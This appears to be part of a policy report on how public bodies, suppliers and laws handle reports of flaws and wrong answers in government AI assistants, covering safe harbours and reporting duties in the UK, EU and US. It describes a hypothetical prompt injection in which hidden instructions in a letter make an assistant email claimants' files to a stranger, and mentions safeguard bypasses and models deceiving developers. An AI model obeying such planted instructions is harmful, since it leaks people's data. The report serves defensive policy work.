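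A public body also cannot promise a finder or supplier absolute secrecy. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for recorded information, and the authority must normally reply within 20 working days. It may withhold information if releasing it would be likely to help criminals, but it must also weigh the public interest. A separate exemption protects information received in confidence if someone could sue over its release. A working prompt for stealing case files should qualify under the first exemption until the flaw is fixed. The case for withholding a one-line summary of a wrong answer that was fixed a year ago is much weaker.

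The simplest preparation is for the public body to keep two records of each report. One would contain the prompt, logs and personal details. The other would give the date of the report, the kind of fault, the layer responsible and the repair, and the body could publish it without waiting for a request.

The last option, keeping a flaw for the government's own use, would do the most damage to trust. An intelligence service might want a prompt injection that works on a foreign ministry's assistant. CISA's ban on submitting reports to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process guards against this in US civilian agencies, and its template includes a promise to use reports only for defence. Anthropic quotes the US government's general view that "responsibly disclosing a newly discovered vulnerability is clearly in the national interest", but this view applies to the vast majority of cases, not all of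 them. Finders elsewhere may have less reassurance. The UK's NCSC is part of GCHQ, a signals intelligence agency, so a British public body that forwards reports there should say in its policy what may happen to them.

### Why a public body's safe harbour stops at the supplier

A safe harbour protects a finder only from the organisation that grants it. GitHub states in its policy that it "cannot bind any third party". A council can invite people to test its assistant, but their questions also pass through an integrator's software and a supplier's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to draw out harmful answers breaks suppliers' usage policies, and that safe harbours may not clearly cover it. Because the tests come through the council's account, the supplier might also see them as misuse by the council and suspend the service.

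In the United Kingdom, testing a supplier's system without the supplier's permission can be a criminal offence. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls it nor has consent from someone who does. A council can consent to tests of its own website, but it probably cannot consent to someone reaching data on a supplier's servers. As passed, the Act contained no defence for good-faith research.

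This also affects how a public body should word its policy, because a promise not to sue does not bind a prosecutor, whereas consent given in advance by the right organisation can make the access lawful. It is less clear how the Act applies to prompts. Asking a public chatbot an odd question is hard to describe as unauthorised access, but a prompt that makes it reveal another person's file might well qualify.

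### Safe harbours written for AI research

Ordinary safe harbours often exclude AI testing. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, although it invites reports of bypasses by email. Its safe harbour applies only if Anthropic decides, in its "sole determination", that the finder acted in good faith. OpenAI's 2024 terms on the bounty platform Bugcrowd went further, promising a safe harbour for research into model problems that followed OpenAI's policy, although the company generally paid no bounties for such problems. Still, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major AI model developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

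HackerOne published a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026 to fill this gap. An organisation that adopts it commits to treating good-faith AI research as authorised, taking no legal action over it, granting limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and supporting the researcher if a third party brings a claim (HackerOne, 2026). The text covers attempts to bypass safeguards and research into unintended outputs, so it could protect someone testing for wrong answers as well as someone looking for a data leak.

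HackerOne's guidance also differs from Anthropic's terms on who judges good faith. It advises organisations not to decide this alone, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. But adopting the text does not add any system to a programme's scope, and the protection covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. A council that adopted it would still need its supplier to do the same or give separate permission.

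CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) noted that adopting the AI safe harbour is voluntary, and it is hard to tell who has done so. HackerOne's older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, is on by default in new programmes, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. The announcement named Anthropic, the UK Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Defense as customers without saying that any of them had adopted it. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's security bounty, the fields for both safe harbours are blank, which may only mean that nobody filled them in. Programmes that adopt the AI safe harbour display a badge, which a finder should look for before starting.

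None of the ten US state AI bills reviewed in Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) has a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. The bills come from seven states and include measures that are now law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They regulate large AI developers and create no offences for researchers. Connecticut's law comes closest to a safe harbour because it counts an act as a cyberattack only if it involves access that is unauthorised or goes beyond what was authorised. An authorised test is therefore not one of the attacks that developers must plan to prevent, but a developer may still treat it as misuse.

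Disclose.io infers that the laws will give developers another reason to refuse requests that merely look like attacks. This could affect someone who has a council's permission to test its assistant and wants an AI tool to write the test prompts. Anthropic already intends Fable 5's safeguards to block help with penetration testing and bug bounties, although security professionals can apply for safeguards better suited to defensive work. The review concerns people who use AI to test other systems. Testing the model itself requires its supplier's permission, which a better definition of cyberattack would not provide.

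A public body can ask for that permission in its contract. The supplier would agree to let anyone following the body's disclosure policy test the model through the body's service, including by repeating a question many times, and not to suspend the service because of those tests. GSA's contract clause lets the US government run its own assessments, but does not clearly extend that right to members of the public. If the supplier refuses, the body should tell finders exactly what its own permission does and does not cover.

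### Measuring what secrecy achieves

Suppliers already hold much of the evidence that could settle the argument over embargoes. For every serious bypass reported in a year, they could give an independent researcher the dates of the report, the first filter, any retraining and any publication, and the date a second person reported the same technique. They could also check their logs to see whether people used the technique more after it became public. The researcher would need a rule for deciding when two bypasses are the same, which Google found difficult in its own programme. Finders may also publish minor bypasses sooner than dangerous ones, so the researcher should compare bypasses of similar severity.

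If other people usually found the same bypass within a month, long secrecy would mostly keep governments and other suppliers uninformed. If rediscovery was rare and misuse rose sharply after publication, suppliers would have a good case for longer embargoes on the prompts. Neither result would justify banning private warnings to other affected suppliers unless those warnings often leaked, so leaks should be counted in the study too.

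On the legal side, twenty public bodies could ask their suppliers for written permission to let outsiders test the AI assistants they supply, and publish the answers. If most suppliers agreed, a standard contract term would solve much of the problem. If most refused, the bodies would have evidence for legislators that voluntary safe harbours do not cover the systems that contain many of the faults.

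## Whether reporting should be required by law

Legislators have been quicker to make suppliers report problems than to protect the people who find them. When the House of Lords debated a cyber security bill in July 2026, the British government repeated that a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act belonged in a separate National Security Bill, which it had not yet published, according to *Policy Pulse*. California has required some AI developers to report incidents since January 2026, and the European Union has required software manufacturers to do so since September 2026. Most of these laws apply only after an attack or a disaster, so they may not help a public body whose supplier ignores its reports.

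Without a legal duty, governments can only advise. In its July 2026 guide, CISA asks suppliers to drop confidentiality terms that stop a researcher from ever disclosing a flaw. *Policy Pulse* describes the guide as "soft law". OpenAI kept the confidentiality agreement for its biology bounty that month. It may not have thought the guide applied to AI models, but it would have faced no penalty for ignoring the advice even if it had.

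### Who must report, and by when

| Law | Who reports what | To whom, and by when | Can an outsider's report trigger the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cyber agency; first warning within 24 hours | Yes, if it gives reliable evidence of an attack or a severe incident |
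| EU NIS2 directive, through national laws | Larger organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers and central government, report significant incidents | A national response team or authority; first warning within 24 hours | Yes, if it reveals such an incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers report serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority; usually within 15 days | Yes, if it shows that the system probably caused serious harm |
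| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Providers report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; without undue delay | Yes, on the same condition |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; within 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, and the public can also report to the office |
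| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers report critical safety incidents | The state; within 72 hours | Yes, if it reveals such an incident |

The table excludes the UK's AI security code and the two US federal measures from June 2026 because none of them requires suppliers to report flaws in AI services.

### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting duty began 15 months before most of its other duties. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security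 incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the manufacturer to report. A council that only uses somebody else's assistant has no duty under it. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, published by Ireland's NCSC, goes further than the law in telling "all entities" to report.

Most reports from finders would not trigger the duty either. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A researcher's own demonstration does not qualify. When Aim Security reported the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in January 2025, there was no sign of an attack, so Microsoft would not have had to report it even if the Act had applied to Copilot.

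The Act also lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, without having to prove an attack. But the platform opened without that function, and ENISA had set no date for adding it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. The platform's 72-hour countdown starts when a company submits its early warning, according to the guide, but the legal deadline runs from when the company learned of the attack. A company that sends its warning after 23 hours and then relies on the countdown could file the full notification 23 hours late.

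The Act's biggest gap for government assistants is hosted services. It covers remote software only as part of a product. The manufacturer must have developed that software, or had it developed under its responsibility, and the product must need it to perform one of its functions. If a company sells a phone app that depends on the company's own servers, the Act can cover both. It generally does not cover a chatbot that people use only through a web browser. It might also not cover the model behind an integrator's app, since the integrator did not develop the model. The Act also applies only to products supplied commercially, which may exclude a ministry's free app.

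Where the Act does apply, a manufacturer must tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and how to protect themselves, which most disclosure policies do not provide for. From December 11, 2027, the manufacturer must also have a disclosure policy and a contact address, and must report a flaw in a component to whoever makes or maintains that component. This last rule would make some integrators forward reports they can now ignore.

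### National coordinators and hosted services under NIS2

The NIS2 directive partly fills the gap for hosted services, because its incident rules apply to organisations in particular sectors whether or not they sell a product. *Policy Pulse* reports that the Dutch version took effect on August 15, 2026 and generally covers organisations with at least 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The directive covers central government bodies but lets each country decide whether to include local authorities. A ministry may therefore have to report an attack on its assistant when a council with the same assistant does not.

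NIS2 also requires each EU country to name a CSIRT as its coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. If a finder or supplier asks for help, the coordinator can identify the companies concerned, contact them and negotiate a disclosure timetable. Finders can ask to remain anonymous. The coordinator handles services as well as products, so it could take a report of prompt injection in a hosted assistant, but it cannot order the supplier to fix the flaw.

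These coordinators are new in much of Europe. ENISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policies in the EU* (2022) found that only Belgium, France, Lithuania and the Netherlands had a national disclosure policy in 2021, and that nine countries had not started work on one. In September 2026 ENISA published contact addresses for coordinators in all 27 EU countries, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. A finder therefore has a contact in each country, but the addresses do not show how well the coordinators would handle a report about a language model.

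### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act is the only EU law of the three written with AI systems in mind. Its main reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A serious incident is one in which the system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
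- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if it disrupts critical infrastructure. A public body that uses the system must also tell the provider immediately, so the company would at least have a record of the fault.

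None of this helps public bodies yet, because EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules from that August to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the high-risk rules will probably cover an assistant that recommends whether to grant a claim, but not one that only explains how appeals work.

For general-purpose models, the duty already applies, but only to suppliers of models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A supplier could learn of such an incident from a claimant or a council, but the harm from one assistant's mistakes about appeals would be hard to fit into the definition of a serious incident.

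### Catastrophes under the California and New York laws

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

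Members of the public can report a critical safety incident directly to the Office of Emergency Services. They must give the date, briefly describe the incident and explain why it qualifies. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. This route is useful to an engineer outside the company who sees evidence of a dangerous model, but not to a claimant who was given the wrong appeal limit, because the claimant could not honestly say that the error qualifies as a critical safety incident.

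New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident similarly and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but doesn't cover less serious incidents. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 led the US government to force the model offline, yet it probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident in either state, because nobody is known to have used it to hurt anyone.

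### The UK's code and the ETSI standard

Britain has relied on guidance for AI. The government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, requires developers and system operators to implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy, but following the code is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, and kept the disclosure policy requirement.

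A system operator is an organisation that deploys an AI system, so both a council that uses an AI assistant and its supplier should publish a disclosure policy. The requirement sets no deadline for replying to people who report problems, names no authority to notify and leaves open whether the policy must cover reports of wrong answers. A supplier could therefore comply with a policy that accepts only reports of data leaks.

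### What the US federal measures cover

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to form a clearinghouse for "software vulnerabilities" in voluntary collaboration with industry, and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Neither provision requires a supplier to report a flaw in an AI service. The clearinghouse could handle an access-control flaw in a chatbot, because a chatbot is partly ordinary software, but nothing in the order deals with faulty outputs.

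The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to access computers illegally, and makes no exception for good-faith research. Someone who uses an AI tool to test a council's assistant therefore has one more reason to get permission from every company involved.

Eight days later, CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive on how fast federal civilian agencies must repair known flaws. The urgency of a repair depends partly on whether the affected system is publicly exposed and whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadlines range from three to 60 days, and some flaws can wait for the next major upgrade.

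The catalogue identifies flaws by CVE number, so an exploited prompt injection with a CVE record could enter it, but a wrong appeal limit could not. The directive also works best for flaws that have a patch, whereas a new prompt injection could easily have none and be exploited before CISA lists it. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's guidance does not address either situation.

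Agencies cannot patch a service that a supplier runs, and the directive binds contractors only through their contracts. The FedRAMP programme has more direct influence over suppliers because it certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) announced that matching rules on repairing and reporting vulnerabilities would become compulsory for certified services on December 7, 2026, and that services that still did not follow them after March 7, 2027 would lose their certification. The notice covers exploitable flaws and exposure to the internet, but contains no indication that an AI service's wrong answers count as vulnerabilities.

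Agencies themselves must report some flaws in commercial products to CISA under BOD 20-01, but suppliers have no matching duty to tell the agencies.

### Gold Eagle and experts' doubts

The clearinghouse that the order called for opened on July 14, 2026 as Gold Eagle. AI tools find the flaws it handles, but the flaws themselves are in ordinary software, such as an open-source library or a hospital's network equipment. According to Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle receives these findings, checks them, removes duplicates and sends them to suppliers through CERT/CC's VINCE platform. CISA tells people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE.

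*White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts doubted whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed rather than just find more of them. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them. According to SC Media, officials had not said at the launch which agency would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

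Figures from the same week support the doubts about repairs. *Policy Pulse* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that some of the volunteers and staff who maintain the software had asked the company to slow down because they needed time to design patches. A clearinghouse can help prioritise these repairs, but it cannot provide the people to make them.

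Gold Eagle could help a public body if an AI tool found a flaw in the software around the body's assistant. Nothing published about the programme gives it a role when the fault is in the model itself.

### Leverage over silent suppliers

The best argument for a legal duty is that a supplier takes a greater risk by ignoring a regulator than by ignoring a customer. Many of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied have no reporting channel, and a council cannot negotiate with a company that does not answer. Contract terms bind only the companies that sign them, whereas a statute can reach every company in the supply chain, including a model developer that has no dealings with the council.

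Existing laws use this power mostly for serious events. That makes sense for reports to a regulator, which could do little with a report of every mistake. If an assistant gives a million answers a month and 2% are wrong, a duty to report each error would produce 20,000 reports a month from a single service, most of them about errors that nobody relied on. A higher threshold would prevent this, but the duty would then not cover most of the faults that public bodies encounter.

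The law could avoid both problems by requiring every company that supplies AI to a public body to answer and forward reports, as a good contract would. The regulator would receive only periodic totals and complaints about suppliers that failed to respond. The Cyber Resilience Act's rules that apply from December 2027 come fairly close to this for security flaws in products. Extending them to hosted services and faulty outputs would help public bodies more than shortening a 72-hour deadline for reporting catastrophes.

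A legal requirement would also cost more. A small integrator might have to keep a staffed contact point for a handful of reports a year. Suppliers could comply by sending prompt, polite refusals, though a refusal is still easier to deal with than no reply.

### Whether liability discourages record-keeping

Lawyers for suppliers reasonably worry that a legal duty to report could turn a company's own records into evidence against it. Most such duties start when a company becomes aware of a problem, and its records show when that was. If it reports late, an internal email can prove the breach. If somebody sues over the underlying harm, the same email can show that staff knew of the fault and left the service running. A cautious company may respond by telling engineers to write less down, keeping its reporting form narrow, or not looking very hard for attacks.

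There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Congress was concerned enough to pass the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats. According to Wiley's alert on *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and its expiry would leave Gold Eagle's participants relying on contracts and policies for protection. Even if renewed, the Act would help little with a wrong appeal limit, because such a mistake is not a cyber threat.

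EU law deals with the worry more narrowly. Under both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability, but a claimant can still sue over the fault and try to prove what the company knew. This division is sensible because a supplier that gained immunity for the fault could report it, leave it unrepaired and be better off than a supplier that had never had the fault.

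Legislators can also reduce suppliers' incentive to avoid learning about vulnerabilities by requiring them to log every report they receive and keep the log for several years. A missing record would then itself be a breach. The liability argument is therefore much stronger against a duty that depends on what a supplier knows than against a duty to keep a contact point open and answer reports.

### Two cases

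Suppose the benefits agency's AI assistant misinterprets the current rules and gives some claimants an appeal deadline of two months instead of one. The supplier's staff know about the error but don't tell the agency or any authority. In another case, an attacker hides instructions in a landlord's letter that make the caseworkers' assistant email claimants' files to a stranger. Both assistants run on the supplier's systems, and staff and claimants use them through a browser.

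| Law | Wrong appeal limit, not reported | Exploited prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No duty, because there was no attack or security incident | Probably no duty for a purely hosted service; a warning within 24 hours if the assistant were a covered product |
| NIS2 | Almost certainly no duty | A warning within 24 hours, if the incident is significant and the agency or supplier is in scope |
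| AI Act | Probably no duty, because the assistant only explains the rules | Possibly a duty from December 2027, if the system is high-risk and the leak breaches fundamental-rights obligations |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No duty | No duty, unless the leak leads to a catastrophe |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No report; both organisations should have a disclosure policy | The same |
| Executive Order 14409 and BOD 26-04 | No duty | No duty on the supplier to report; an agency may face a repair deadline if the flaw has a CVE record |

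In the second case, an EU agency would probably have to act first under data protection law, which gives it 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach that puts people at risk. The theft of even a few files could trigger this duty. In the first case, about 4,800 claimants a year would receive the wrong limit, and none of the laws in the table would clearly require the supplier to tell anyone. The agency would have to discover the error itself and rely on its contract to get the model corrected.

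An outsider could change the outcome of the second case by sending the supplier proof of the attack, since the supplier could no longer say it was unaware. Sending proof of the wrong appeal limit, even repeatedly, would not start any legal deadline.

### Evidence due by 2028

The new laws will produce some of the evidence needed to judge them. ENISA must publish its first report on trends by September 2028, 24 months after the EU duty starts. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents every year from January 2027. Both publications would be more useful if they counted AI products separately and included how many cases began with an outsider's report and how long each repair took.

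The Cyber Resilience Act covers installed products but leaves out many hosted ones, so researchers could use it to test whether a legal duty to report speeds up repairs. They could study suppliers that sell both kinds of AI product and compare repair times before and after the duty begins in September 2026. Hosted products are usually quicker to fix, so the researchers should compare how much repair times changed for each kind. If repair times improved much more for installed products, legislators would have a good reason to extend the duty to hosted services.

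Reporting duties might lead suppliers to keep fewer records to protect themselves from liability. To test this, bug bounty platforms and national coordinators could count the reports they passed to each supplier, and an auditor could compare those counts with the supplier's own log. If suppliers logged a smaller share of reports after the duties began, they were probably keeping fewer records to protect themselves, and any new duty should come with a rule on keeping logs.

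No law will by itself produce figures on faulty outputs, so one country could require its ministries to publish, for a year, how many wrong answers people reported, how many the ministries traced to a supplier's model, and how many the supplier corrected. Contracts and voluntary channels would be enough if suppliers corrected most of these errors within a few weeks, but if they left most of the reports unanswered, there would be a strong case for a legal duty to respond.
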